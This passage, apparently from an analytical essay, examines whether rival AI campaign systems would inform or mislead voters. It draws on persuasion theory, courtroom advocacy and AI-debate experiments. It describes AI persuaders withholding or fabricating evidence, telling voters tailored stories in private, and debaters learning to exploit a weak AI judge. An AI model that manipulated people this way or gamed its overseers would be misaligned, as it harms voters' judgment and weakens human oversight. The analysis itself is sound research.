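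The lenient audit neither helps nor harms the nurse. Without the audit, she would have picked the better candidate 60% of the time by always voting for Baker. With it, she is right in 40 of the 80 cases where Adams passes and in all 20 where he fails, which is also 60%. On the truth test, her beliefs are no less accurate than before, but Adams gets the whole benefit of the investigation.

### Adding an opponent

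Suppose Baker's system also commissions an audit, which always favours Baker when he is better and favours him nine times out of ten even when he isn't. A result for Baker is weak evidence, but Adams's lenient audit left the nurse's probability that Adams is better at exactly 0.5, and this result lowers it to about 0.47. Adams now wins only when he is better and Baker's audit favours him, which is 4 cases in 100 instead of 80. He would do much better with a strict audit, which wins him 40 cases whatever Baker does.

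*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) examined the conventional wisdom that competition brings out all the relevant information. In its model, the parties can withhold information but cannot lie, because what they say can be verified. A sophisticated and well-informed listener may not need competition. If Adams could publish the costs of his hospital plan and doesn't, she assumes that they are bad. Competition is generally not enough to protect a listener who doesn't draw that conclusion from silence. It helps her most when the parties' interests are strongly opposed, because Baker then wants to publish any fact that Adams wants to hide.

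Ravindran and Cui (2022), in *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games*, proved a stronger result for persuaders who choose what to investigate. Their persuaders choose their investigations at the same time and have zero-sum interests, so one side's gain is the other's loss. For nearly all such preferences, the audience learns the full truth in every equilibrium, meaning every combination of choices that no side would want to change on its own.

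1. Either side can reveal everything. Adams can therefore secure a winning chance of 0.4 whatever Baker does, and Baker can secure 0.6.
2. The two chances add up to 1. If Adams were getting more than 0.4, Baker would be getting less than 0.6 and would switch to revealing everything. So in equilibrium Adams gets exactly 0.4 and Baker exactly 0.6.
3. Suppose Baker's investigation sometimes leaves the nurse in doubt. Adams could then commission an audit that always passes him when he is better and passes him only very rarely when he is not. A pass from such an audit is strong enough evidence to outweigh whatever doubt Baker left. Adams would win all of the 40 cases in which he is better, and now and then one of the other 60. That is more than 0.4, which step 2 rules out, so Baker's investigation cannot leave any doubt. The same argument applies to Adams's.

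The nurse ends up voting for the better candidate every time, even though neither campaign cares whether she is well informed. Each campaign reveals the truth because the other would exploit any doubt it left. Ravindran and Cui advise people who can choose their experts to add the expert who disagrees most with the ones they already have.

This is the strongest support formal theory gives the marketplace of ideas. It requires a Bayesian audience that sees how each side produced its evidence, and persuaders who have opposed interests, can choose from a rich enough set of investigations, and cannot fabricate results. An election with AI persuaders meets some of these conditions much better than others.

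### Does the nurse know where the evidence came from?

The nurse could discount the lenient audit correctly because she knew how lenient it was. In a private chat, Adams's system can tell her the result without mentioning how the auditors worked or that three earlier audits reached the opposite result. If she assumed every pass came from a strict audit, Adams could commission an audit that was certain to pass him, and win every time. A rule that made campaigns publish all the research they commission would help, but only with voters who took the published research into account.

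Taking account of what several persuaders say is also hard. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) finds that competition can also force AI advisers to be informative when the user chooses among them, and notes earlier proofs that even calculating the best response to several persuaders is intractable in the worst case. Gentzkow and Kamenica's *Competition in Persuasion* (2011), a companion to their *Bayesian Persuasion*, openly states a related assumption: no persuader can drown out another with masses of useless messages, because the listener processes everything without effort. That assumption is badly wrong for a voter with two AI systems on her phone, each making dozens of claims per conversation.

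The ban on fabrication does not hold either. Participants in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues hardly noticed false claims. If Adams's system can invent an audit, a rational nurse who knows this will give little weight to any audit it reports, including a real one. Baker's system can restore some of the lost information by exposing inventions, but only if the nurse can check the facts herself, as she can with a bill number. When a claim rests on a confidential source or a forecast, she has only the two systems' conflicting statements.

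### What each side is able to investigate

The theorem holds only if each campaign can settle the matter alone. Ravindran and Cui show that fairly crude tools can be enough. In one of their examples, two lobbyists argue over a chemical that may be harmful. Each can commission only one standard kind of test and controls only how many people the scientists test. The politician still learns the truth, because either lobbyist can pay for as many tests as it takes. That requires an unlimited budget, which no campaign has. Also, no number of tests could establish by November how a hospital plan will work out over ten years.

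When persuaders have a narrower choice of investigations, rivalry can leave the audience less informed than a single persuader would. Ravindran and Cui construct a case in which the audience starts with a belief of 0.5 and each persuader has three options: say nothing, run a fairly informative experiment, or run one that barely shifts beliefs. The first persuader does well only if the audience's final belief is exactly 0.25 or 0.75, the second only if it is exactly 0.26 or 0.74, and each does badly if it lands on the rival's values. Either of them alone would run the informative experiment. Together, each can use the tiny experiment to move the belief away from the other's targets, so both choose the tiny one and the audience ends up between about 0.47 and 0.53. No real campaign has such peculiar aims, but the example proves that opposed interests aren't sufficient on their own to inform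 the audience, and that the choice of investigations matters too.

Gentzkow and Kamenica give a more realistic example. Two companies each sell a drug that works well for a given customer with probability 0.2. Half the customers always buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy that drug only if it is more likely than not to work well. Each company can reveal how well its own drug works for each customer, or reveal nothing.

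| | Company 2 reveals nothing | Company 2 reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Company 1 reveals nothing | 25% / 25% | 40% / 20% |
| Company 1 reveals | 20% / 40% | 34% / 34% |

The figures are the shares of customers who buy from company 1 and company 2. Both companies would be better off if both revealed, but whatever one does, the other does better by keeping quiet, so customers learn nothing. If the two companies colluded, customers would learn everything. If each company could test the other's drug, it would want to publish the other's failures, and full disclosure would become an equilibrium.

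Gentzkow and Kamenica call an environment "Blackwell-connected" if each persuader, whatever the others are doing, can single-handedly bring about any more informative outcome that all of them could produce together. They prove that this condition is necessary and sufficient to guarantee that rivalry never yields less information than collusion, whatever the persuaders want. For elections, this is an argument for negative campaigning, because rivalry would guarantee much less if Adams's system could talk only about Adams and Baker's only about Baker. Teja, Ghalme and Gujar (2026) studied that situation in *Multi-Sender Bayesian Persuasion with Imperfect Information*, with each persuader seeing and reporting only its own part of the facts. They found that honest reporting is then an equilibrium only for some starting beliefs, unless the listener commits in advance to a rule for turning evidence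 into a decision. A voter can hardly make such a commitment credible to the campaigns, because her ballot is secret.

A limited budget for sending messages also changes what an opponent does. *Timely Persuasion with Opposing Senders* (Gundogan and Bastopcu, 2026) models two persuaders who report truthfully on something that keeps changing, such as whether hospital waiting lists are growing or shrinking, and who control only how often they report each kind of news. Suppose the nurse leans towards Baker, and shrinking lists are good news for Adams. If Adams's system hardly ever reported growing lists, she would stop listening, so it has to use part of its budget on bad news to keep her attention. If Baker's system reports a little of the bad news too, this helps Adams, because his system can then send less bad news and more good news. Baker's best policy is therefore either silence or full-scale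 rebuttal, depending on the two budgets. The nurse gains from the rivalry if Baker chooses full-scale rebuttal, but if he stays silent, she does no better than if she had ignored every report.

### Facts that neither side wants to publish

Opposed interests look like the easiest condition for an election to meet, since only one candidate can win. If the campaigns care only about winning, any fact that would change the result helps one of them, so by the theorem it will come out. Ravindran and Cui add that persuaders may still withhold facts that wouldn't affect the decision. Suppose Adams and Baker would both have to raise taxes by the same amount. That gives the nurse no reason to prefer one to the other, so neither campaign gains by telling her.

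She might still want to know about the tax rise, because she could stay at home, vote for a minor candidate or write to her representative about it. Campaigns also care about things besides winning. If the same hospital company funds both, or if both expect to face an angry public in office, each may prefer to keep the tax rise quiet even if that loses it a few votes, so their interests partly coincide. Ravindran and Cui show that the audience still learns nearly everything when the persuaders' interests are close to fully opposed, but this is not guaranteed when their interests are less opposed. More disagreement between persuaders can even produce less information.

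The theorem also assumes that both sides choose at once, while real campaigns respond to each other over months. Ravindran and Cui found preferences for which the truth always comes out if the persuaders move simultaneously but may stay hidden if they take turns.

Even when every condition holds, fully informing voters can leave most of them worse off. Ravindran and Cui show this with three voters. Suppose Adams will build one new hospital, and nobody knows whether the north or the south will get it. A northern voter slightly prefers Adams if the north gets it and strongly prefers Baker if the south does. A southern voter has the reverse preferences, and a third voter always supports Adams. While the location is unknown, both regional voters choose Baker as the safer option, and Baker wins by two votes to one. Once the location is known, the voter whose region gets the hospital joins the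 third voter and elects Adams. The election would pass the truth test perfectly, but the northern and southern voters would both do worse on average than they did without the information, because each has more to lose than to gain.

### An audience that adopts the best-fitting story

The models described so far assume that everyone agrees on what a piece of evidence means. In politics, people often know the facts already and argue about how to interpret them. *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2021) studies persuaders who cannot add or change facts but can offer a story that explains them. The listener adopts whichever story makes the known facts most probable.

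Suppose Adams chaired the state hospital board for ten years. Waiting lists grew in each of the first five years and shrank in each of the last five, so his record is five losses followed by five wins. If each year's result was a fair coin toss, whoever was in charge, the probability of that exact record is 1 in 1,024.

A story of sudden change fits the record far better. If bad years were certain through the fifth year and something then made good years certain, the record had a probability of 1. Adams's system will credit the change to Adams, saying that a capable chairman was bound to turn the hospitals around like this and an incapable one could never have done it. Baker's system can reply that federal money arrived in the sixth year and would have produced the same record under anyone. The nurse begins with a probability of 0.4 that Adams is capable, so the fit of each story is 0.4 times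 the probability it gives the record if he is capable, plus 0.6 times the probability it gives the record if he is not.

| Story | Probability of the record if Adams is capable | Probability if he is not | Fit | Nurse's belief that he is capable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance (the truth) | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.4 |
| Adams turned it around | 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Federal money did it | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 |

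When the true account is its only rival, Adams's story wins by about 400 to 1, and the nurse becomes certain that he is capable. The true account loses because it attributes the record to chance, and chance makes no particular record likely. There are 1,024 possible records, and for each of them somebody could invent a story afterwards that made it inevitable. A careful statistician would discount a story for being invented this way, but the listener in this model doesn't, and Schwartzstein and Sunderam point out that social scientists also find it hard.

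Their example is an investor looking at an entrepreneur whose first two companies failed and whose next three succeeded. In truth, every company in the example has the same chance of success. Under that assumption, the record has a probability of 1.7%, and the investor should give the next company a 57% chance of success. If a persuader says that only the last three companies count, the record has a probability of 8.3% under that story, and the forecast rises to 80%. If the investor is willing to consider any story, a persuader can raise the forecast as high as 99%.

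### Why competing stories cancel the evidence

Baker's story beats Adams's because of a general trade-off between fit and movement. Schwartzstein and Sunderam measure movement as the largest factor by which a story raises the listener's probability for any possibility. Adams's story raises the nurse's probability from 0.4 to 1, a factor of 2.5. They prove that a story's fit can be at most 1 divided by this factor, which is 0.4 for Adams's story, as in the table. A story that fits perfectly makes the facts look inevitable, so they give the listener no reason to change her mind.

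An opponent can therefore always beat a story that shifts the listener's estimate by offering one that shifts it less. Schwartzstein and Sunderam prove that if one persuader wants the estimate higher, another wants it lower, and the listener will consider any story, then the only equilibrium leaves her estimate where it started. In the entrepreneur example, the investor returns to the 50% he assumed before looking at the record.

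The nurse goes back to 0.4 and votes for Baker. Since Adams's record was luck, 0.4 is the right belief. But if he really had turned the hospitals around, the story about federal money would have fitted just as well, and she would have ignored good evidence. With the starting beliefs used above, the same voter can judge much better or worse depending on who is talking to her and how she reasons.

| Situation | Adams's chance of winning her vote | How often she picks the better candidate |
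|---|---|---|
| No persuaders | 0% | 60% |
| Bayesian voter, Adams's system alone | 80% | 60% |
| Bayesian voter, both systems, all the theorem's conditions met | 40% | 100% |
| Voter who adopts the best-fitting story, both systems | 0% | 60% |

In the last row Baker wins because the nurse already leaned towards him. Schwartzstein and Sunderam note that a persuader has an advantage when he wants people to believe what they are already inclined to believe. Two equally good systems with equal reach would then preserve whatever lead a candidate had when the campaign began.

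In the model, honest people also have a reason to tell false stories. Someone who only wants the nurse to reach the correct 0.4 will fail if he sticks to the truth about chance, because Adams's story fits better, but he would succeed with the false story about federal money. In the entrepreneur example, a false story that leads to the correct forecast can fit the record 29 times better than the truth. Schwartzstein and Sunderam suggest that a climate scientist who feels obliged to mention that some short-term variation in temperature is noise may be at a similar disadvantage.

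This bleak picture rests on strong assumptions about the audience. The listener never thinks of a story herself, doesn't distrust a story because of who tells it, and picks one instead of weighing several. Schwartzstein and Sunderam report that their main results survive, in a weaker form, when listeners are more sceptical or average over the stories they hear. Competition also neutralises only evidence that people can read in several ways, though a politician's record contains a lot of it. If everyone agrees on what an audit result means, no story can explain it away, and enough evidence of that kind settles the matter.

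Persuading people is easier in private, where each can be told a different story. Schwartzstein and Sunderam describe a broker who wants two people to invest in a fund that has done well. Pat doubts that the fund is good, and Oscar is more hopeful but thinks that past returns don't indicate quality. The broker could win over each of them separately, but in public he has to tell both the same story, and no single story works. Oscar finds high returns unsurprising, so he will accept only a story in which they are common, but if they are common they are too weak as evidence to convince Pat. A television advertisement aimed at a million voters has the same problem, which a system that texts each of them privately avoids. This result concerns a lone persuader, and an opponent who could also tailor his stories might undo the advantage.

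### What greater ability changes

In both kinds of model, the persuader works out what to say without effort. In *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?*, Wojtowicz (2024) studied how hard this is by asking whether any selection from a given stock of facts would raise a listener's belief in a claim to a target level. He proved that this problem is NP-complete, which means that checking a proposed selection is quick but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly. Each fact can change how the listener interprets the others. Baker's vote against the hospital budget looks better once the nurse knows that he backed a larger one, and may look worse again once the nurse also learns how he meant to pay for it. Thirty facts allow more than a billion selections, and in the worst case the search time grows exponentially with the number of facts.

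Wojtowicz thinks this helps explain why law, lobbying and campaigning have always needed so many clever people, and why their audiences accept arguments they could in principle have assembled themselves. He concedes that cherry-picking is often easy. The result concerns the worst case, so AI could still be much better than people at the cases that come up in practice. A human campaign team could look for a selection that works for the whole state, or perhaps for nurses as a group, whereas Adams's system can look for one that works for this nurse.

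She can quickly check that the facts in front of her favour Adams, but not whether the facts he left out would reverse the conclusion. Finding those is a search of the same kind, and Baker's system is equipped for it, whereas a weak opponent might never find them. For a Bayesian audience, then, greater ability on both sides should help, because it brings each campaign closer to the theorem's requirement that either side could settle the matter alone. But greater skill at searching will not give the nurse unlimited attention, show her how Adams's system chose its facts, or stop either system from inventing some.

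If voters adopt whichever story best fits the facts, they learn less as the persuaders become more capable. A human campaign for Baker might fail to explain away Adams's good years, and his record would then influence voters. A superhuman persuader working for Baker would nearly always succeed, and Adams's system would do the same for his bad years. As both systems improved, the candidates' records would have less effect on how people voted.

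## Does the courtroom defence of opposing advocates carry over to elections?

Like voters, most jurors are amateurs who have to choose between two skilled advocates who want to win. English and American courts have relied on this arrangement for centuries, and its defenders argue that each lawyer will expose whatever the other would rather hide. But trials also have rules that make this rivalry useful to the jury, and elections have few of them.

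### Why two advocates may search harder than one investigator

Legal scholars contrast the adversarial process with the inquisitorial process of continental Europe. In an inquisitorial trial, the judge leads the search for facts and often questions the witnesses (Parisi, 2002, *Rent-Seeking Through Litigation*). In an adversarial trial, the parties' lawyers do this work and the judge stays largely passive. The contrast is less sharp in practice, because continental judges also depend on the parties for much of their evidence.

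*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) gives an economic reason for leaving the search for truth to people who are paid to win. A neutral investigator who finds good evidence for both sides has worked hard, but the case looks as undecided as if he had found nothing. If his pay depends on the decision, he may earn nothing for half of his work. *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) sets out a simple version of the model, in which nobody can forge or hide evidence and the decision maker cannot verify how hard anyone searched.

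In an invented example, a state has to decide whether to expand a hospital, close it or leave it alone. A search for reasons to expand it and a search for reasons to close it each cost $10,000 and succeed with probability 0.4. If exactly one search succeeds, the state acts on the result. Otherwise it leaves the hospital alone. A flat fee would give nobody a reason to search, so the state offers a bonus that depends on its decision.

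- **One neutral investigator** gets the bonus if the state acts. One search earns it with probability 0.4. Two searches earn it with probability 0.48, because they sometimes both succeed and cancel out. The second search adds only 0.08, so the bonus must be at least $125,000 to make that search worth $10,000. On average, the state pays $60,000 for $20,000 of work.
- **Two advocates** each get a bonus only if the state decides their way. If both search, each wins with probability 0.24, and an advocate who doesn't search never wins. A bonus of about $42,000 is enough for each of them, and on average the state pays $20,000 for the same work.

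If each search succeeded at least half the time, no bonus would get the neutral investigator to do both, because the second search would be at least as likely to spoil the first one's success as to make up for its failure.

The courtroom defence applies when searching for evidence takes enough effort that people need a motive to do it. Adams's and Baker's campaigns have that motive, but AI reduces the effort. The nurse can ask an ordinary chatbot for the evidence on both sides, and looking at the second side takes her almost no extra work. The advocates' advantage over a neutral investigator should therefore shrink as searching gets easier.

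Beniers and colleagues also found that one side's success can discourage the other. If Baker's campaign has already found damaging evidence, Adams's campaign may at best be able to cancel it out, and it will try only if balanced evidence would help Adams. The nurse leans towards Baker when the evidence is balanced, so cancelling it out would not win Adams her vote.

Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, showed that the adversarial process can be better even when a neutral arbitrator is as well informed, on average, as the two parties. Its advantage comes from the burden of proof. As chairman of the hospital board, Adams would have the minutes showing who proposed closing a ward. A judge can rule that he must produce them or lose the point, and the court can then draw an inference from his silence. A neutral investigator who comes back without the minutes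 may simply have failed to find them. The nurse could also hold Adams's silence against him, but only if she knew that he had the minutes.

Neutral investigators also have an advantage, since they have no reason to pick extreme evidence. *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000) compares a court that averages all the evidence with one that relies on the most favourable item from each side, and finds that neither is always better. *Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony* (Emons and Fluet) describes an arbiter who knows that both sides exaggerate and corrects for it by averaging what they say. This works well if the two sides exaggerate by similar amounts.

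Relying on opposing advocates works badly if the evidence is lopsided. Suppose nine studies estimate how many weeks Adams's plan would cut from hospital waiting times. Two find that waits would grow by a week, four find no change, two find a cut of one week, and one finds a cut of twelve. The average is a cut of 1.3 weeks. If Adams's system cites the twelve-week study and Baker's cites a one-week increase, a voter who splits the difference will expect a cut of five and a half weeks. Baker's system could explain how unusual the twelve-week study is, but only if it knew that Adams's system had cited that study.

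### Cross-examination needs a reply

In a trial, the lawyers know what the other side has told the jury, and they can question its witnesses. The American jurist John Henry Wigmore called cross-examination the "greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth", but warned that a lawyer could also use it to make the truth look false. Fluet and Lanzi (2026), in *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, quote both remarks, note how little theory or evidence there is about how cross-examination works, and build a model to study it.

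In the simplest case, a plaintiff has shown the court one piece of evidence and may be hiding another that would lose her the case. She cannot lie outright. The judge is ready to decide in her favour, so the defendant's lawyer has nothing to lose by questioning her. He chooses questions that make her look evasive as often as possible, whether or not she is hiding anything.

For any given evidence, this does not reduce the number of wrong verdicts, because it saves some defendants who deserved to win but defeats some plaintiffs who deserved to win. Adams's lenient audit had the same effect, changing the nurse's vote without making it more accurate. Plaintiffs also expect to win less often, so they put less effort into finding evidence, and verdicts become worse overall.

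The result changes if the plaintiff's own lawyer can question her again afterwards and let her explain the answers that sounded evasive. For any given evidence, courts then reach fewer wrong verdicts than they would without cross-examination. Plaintiffs still have less reason to gather evidence, so the overall result depends on which effect is stronger.

When Baker's system attacks what Adams's system has told the nurse, she also needs to hear Adams's reply, because Baker's system can attack true claims too.

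### Tullock's objection

The economist Gordon Tullock thought the adversarial process was a mistake. Zywicki quotes his main calculation in *Gordon Tullock's Critique of the Common Law*. If each party supplies 45% of the resources that go into an American trial and the government supplies the other 10%, then only 55% of the resources push towards the right verdict and 45% push against it, because one of the parties is in the wrong. If the government supplies 90% in an inquisitorial trial and each party supplies 5%, then 95% push towards the right verdict.

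Balance doesn't answer the objection, because the two parties in this example spend the same amount. If Adams and Baker had equal budgets and equally strong models, half of the campaigns' spending would still support the weaker case.

However, the probability of a right verdict can differ from the share of resources spent by the side that is right, because a dollar achieves less for the wrong side if a false case is harder to defend than a true one. Tullock in effect assumes that accuracy gives little advantage (k is close to zero). He admitted that his preference for European courts was "more a matter of feeling" than of statistics.

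Tullock also compared litigation to an arms race. Spending that improves one side's chances hurts the other side's equally, so both keep spending and much of the money cancels out. He thought the total cost of American litigation came close to the total amount at stake, and that courts could get similar results more cheaply by flipping a coin. If one side can't keep up, its opponent gains an advantage unrelated to the merits of the case. Demougin and Deffains, in *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting*, found that an adversarial trial always achieves a given level of justice at a lower social cost. But they found that personal wealth largely determines how much each party can investigate, which may lead to large inequalities.

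Active judges can limit this waste. In Parisi's model, the parties spend less when the judge gives more weight to evidence the court has gathered, or examines the parties' evidence more closely. Close scrutiny also makes it worthwhile for the court to rely more on the parties' evidence. This counts against relying on rival campaigns in an election, because nobody scrutinises what their systems tell voters.

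Tullock's remedy would be much worse in an election than in a courtroom. An investigating judge usually has no stake in a dispute between neighbours, but a government that investigated the candidates and told voters who was right would be judging its own re-election. According to Parisi, the legal scholar Richard Posner made a milder form of this complaint about courts, arguing that the inquisitorial process gives judges more power and enlarges the state. So rival campaigns may be the better choice for elections even if Tullock was right about trials.

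The legal ethicist Monroe Freedman offered another defence of the adversarial process, arguing that one of its essential functions is to maintain a free society in which individual rights are central. On this view, a person facing prison should have someone on their side, even if a neutral inquiry would be better at finding the truth. Adams and Baker can make a similar claim to be heard as candidates, but that claim protects them rather than the nurse, who needs protection from their AI systems.

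### What a trial has and a campaign lacks

The defence of opposing advocates takes for granted much of what happens around them in a courtroom.

| | In a trial | In a campaign with private AI conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Jurors must sit through both cases | Voters can ignore either system, or both |
| Record | The jury and both sides hear the same evidence | Each system talks to each voter alone |
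| Evidence | Rules keep out much hearsay and unfairly prejudicial material | Campaigns can pass on rumours and appeal to fear |
| Lying | Witnesses who lie under oath risk prosecution | Few false claims bring any penalty before election day |
| Referee | A neutral judge rules on objections and instructs the jury | Nobody neutral takes part |

Some of these differences matter less than others. Tullock thought rules of evidence did harm by keeping relevant facts from the jury, and he preferred the European practice of admitting hearsay but giving it less weight. A sensible voter might do the same with rumours. Uneven attention is a bigger problem. The nurse may answer Adams's texts because they arrive on her day off and ignore Baker's because they arrive during a shift. Even if both campaigns send the same number of messages, she is then like a juror who went home after hearing the prosecution.

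The lack of a shared record weakens the courtroom comparison most. Courts forbid lawyers to discuss a case privately with jurors during a trial, but an AI system that texts voters one at a time holds similar private discussions with the whole electorate. The fastest systems in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues made 37 checkable claims per conversation. At that rate, Adams's system would make almost 15 million claims in 400,000 conversations, and Baker's system would never see them.

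Baker's campaign could learn which arguments were common by asking supporters to forward the messages they receive from Adams's system, but it would probably miss a claim made only to nurses with mortgages. A lawyer who told one juror that the hospital was safe and another that it was about to close would lose the case once the jurors compared notes, but voters don't have to meet and deliberate before they vote.

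The nurse could rebuild the record herself by pasting what Adams's system told her into her conversation with Baker's system, then taking the answer back to Adams's system. This would give her the cross-examination and the reply that Fluet and Lanzi found important. But it would take patience, and the voters who most need a correction may not suspect that anything is wrong.

### Two AI systems before a human judge

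Research on AI debate comes closer to a courtroom test of equally strong AI advocates. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge decides between them. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the idea in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Someone who would never find the flaw in an expert's argument might recognise it when a rival expert points it out. The idea depends on the premise that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie, which *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) examines. If the premise holds, k should be clearly positive once there is an opponent.

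Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one assigned answer, whether or not that answer is right. If only Adams's system talks to the nurse, the arrangement is a kind of consultancy.

In early experiments in 2022, short debates didn't help people answer hard reading questions. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) reported a much better result, using models that are now long out of date. Human judges answered questions about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read and they could not. The judges chose the right answer 60% of the time without help, 78% with consultancy and 88% with debate.

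Khan and colleagues also tried making the systems more persuasive, for example by generating up to 16 drafts of each argument and picking the one most likely to convince a judge. With AI models as judges, greater persuasiveness made verdicts less accurate when a single consultant argued unopposed, but more accurate when two debaters argued opposing sides. A defender of balanced competition would hope for this result.

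But the debaters had help that Adams and Baker would not have. Software checked every quotation against the story and marked the genuine ones, so the judges could tell if a debater had invented a passage. The debaters could also read a text that settled the question. Later work reviewed by Carro and colleagues found that debate does not consistently help when the debaters have no such hidden information.

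### Debate on contested and unfamiliar claims

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested debate on COVID-19, a subject people have strong feelings about. They recruited 68 judges, half with mainstream views on the subject and half with sceptical ones. The judges assessed factual claims, such as whether homemade cloth masks block fewer germs than surgical masks. In the debates, two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o argued for three rounds, cited sources and answered the judge's questions. A session took about 11 minutes.

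Carro and colleagues tested claims about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary living things). They recruited 507 people for five conditions, including debate and consultancy. About half of the participants in each condition began with a false general belief about the topic. Both debaters were copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and each wrote three arguments of up to 100 words.

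The table gives the share of right answers before and after people heard from the AI.

| Judges | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, all judges | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Rahman and colleagues, mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Rahman and colleagues, sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| Carro and colleagues | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |

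Debate raised judges' accuracy in every row of the table. Judges with mainstream views were 15.2 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy, mostly because consultancy made them less accurate. Sceptical judges became more accurate under both, and debate's 4.7-point lead among them was small enough to be due to chance.

In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, the opponent mainly kept people from giving up true beliefs. Judges with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of consultancy sessions but only 8.6% of debates. Debate was not clearly better at correcting people who started out wrong. Among judges who were very sure of a wrong answer, 33% changed to the right one after a debate and 42% after consultancy, a difference that could be chance. So if the nurse correctly believes that Baker supported the hospital budget, Baker's system may help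 her keep that belief, but it may do less for her neighbour, who is certain of the opposite.

The consultancy sessions also provide evidence about k. Judges who started out wrong switched about 75% of the time when the consultant argued for the right answer, while judges who started out right switched about 51% of the time when it argued for a wrong one. Truth therefore seems to have had some advantage even without an opposing advocate, unlike in the political conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues studied. The comparison is imperfect because judges who started out wrong may have been less sure of their answers. But a lone AI still persuaded about half of the judges who started out right to switch to a wrong answer, which is a good reason to want a second AI in the conversation.

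The gain in the experiment by Carro and colleagues is larger but less impressive than it looks. People in the debate condition began below 50%, worse than guessing, so they had more room to improve than those in the consultancy condition. After short arguments from a very capable model and equally short rebuttals, they were still less than eight points above 50%, and more than two in five had the wrong answer.

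Combining people's answers worked better. When Carro and colleagues sorted participants into groups and counted votes, the majority was right 62.5% of the time after debate, up from 43.1% before. Letting participants discuss the debate added no further improvement. The voting result is mildly encouraging for elections, where many votes can average out individual mistakes, but the wrong side can still win when many people make the same mistake.

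### Judges who know less than the debaters

The knowledge gap between a superhuman persuader and its audience might be so wide that people can no longer tell which side is right. Researchers can study such gaps by using weaker AI models as judges, but the results are mixed. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9% without debate to 90.4% with it, while that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

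Debate can help even when the gap between judge and debaters is large. The human judges gained from it, though they were probably further behind the debaters than most of the AI judges were. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers a more precise explanation than the size of the gap. In its experiments, one model proposed solutions to programming and logic problems, a second criticised them, and a weaker model decided whether each solution was correct. Adding the critic helped in three of five combinations of models and made no difference in the other two.

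Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and when the judge checked the critic's objections instead of taking its word for them. In the two combinations where it failed, the critic was no better at this than the judge, and the judge did less checking when there was a critic. Five combinations are too few to establish a general rule, but the explanation makes sense, because a judge gains nothing from a critic who knows no more than it does and can't tell good objections from bad ones without checking them.

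Baker's system would easily have more information about hospital budgets than the nurse has. But it is much less certain that she would check its objections, especially if they were about forecasts rather than bill numbers.

Elasky and colleagues also found that the critic's first response supplied almost all of the benefit, and that later rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable. Replies matter more in Fluet and Lanzi's model because the critic there has a different aim. The cross-examiner attacks every witness whose testimony hurts his case, so an honest witness needs a chance to recover, whereas the AI critic was free to agree with a correct solution. Baker's system would behave more like the cross-examiner.

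Discussion with other judges can lead a judge away from the right answer. Carro and colleagues formed juries from three copies of the same AI model, gave some of the copies false beliefs to start with, and let them discuss a debate. A judge who alone had the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while a judge who alone had the wrong answer corrected it only 17.7% of the time. On juries made up of different models, the pattern reversed. Wrong positions may therefore be more persuasive inside uniform groups, though the difference was no longer statistically clear once the researchers allowed for how confident the judges were. Because the judges were AI models following instructions about what to believe, the experiment also can't show whether a town where everyone votes the same way would behave like a uniform jury.

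### From verdicts to votes

In the debates with human judges, both sides used the same model and had the same opportunity to speak, so they were balanced in model strength and reach. Their effects were meant to be unequal, because the side with the right answer was supposed to win. The results support balanced competition as a way to help people find the truth, since people who heard two equally strong AI systems became more accurate, while people who heard only one generally did not.

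But the judges had an easier job than voters. They considered one claim at a time and had agreed to read or listen to both sides. A voter has to combine claims about hospitals, taxes and a candidate's honesty into a single choice, and she may not have heard both sides on any of them.

The format also restricted the debaters. They took turns or wrote at the same time, they stuck to the question, and in the experiment by Carro and colleagues neither side could write more than 300 words in total. Adams's system could write that much in about a second, change the subject whenever Baker had the better argument, and come back the next day if the nurse seemed unconvinced.

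No one had trained the debaters on how these judges reacted, either. The studies by Rahman and colleagues and by Carro and colleagues used ordinary commercial models instructed to argue. A campaign could tune its system on voters' reactions, with a reward model like the one Hackenburg and colleagues used. Research on training AI debaters has given mixed results so far. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which training debaters against a weaker AI judge made the judge more accurate at mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. In an election, both Adams's and Baker's systems would be learning about voters' weaknesses.

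Better experiments could reproduce many of these conditions. Researchers could let the systems write without a length limit, or train them on voters' reactions first. But the researchers would still need questions with known answers so they could count how often people were right, and choosing a governor is only partly that kind of question.

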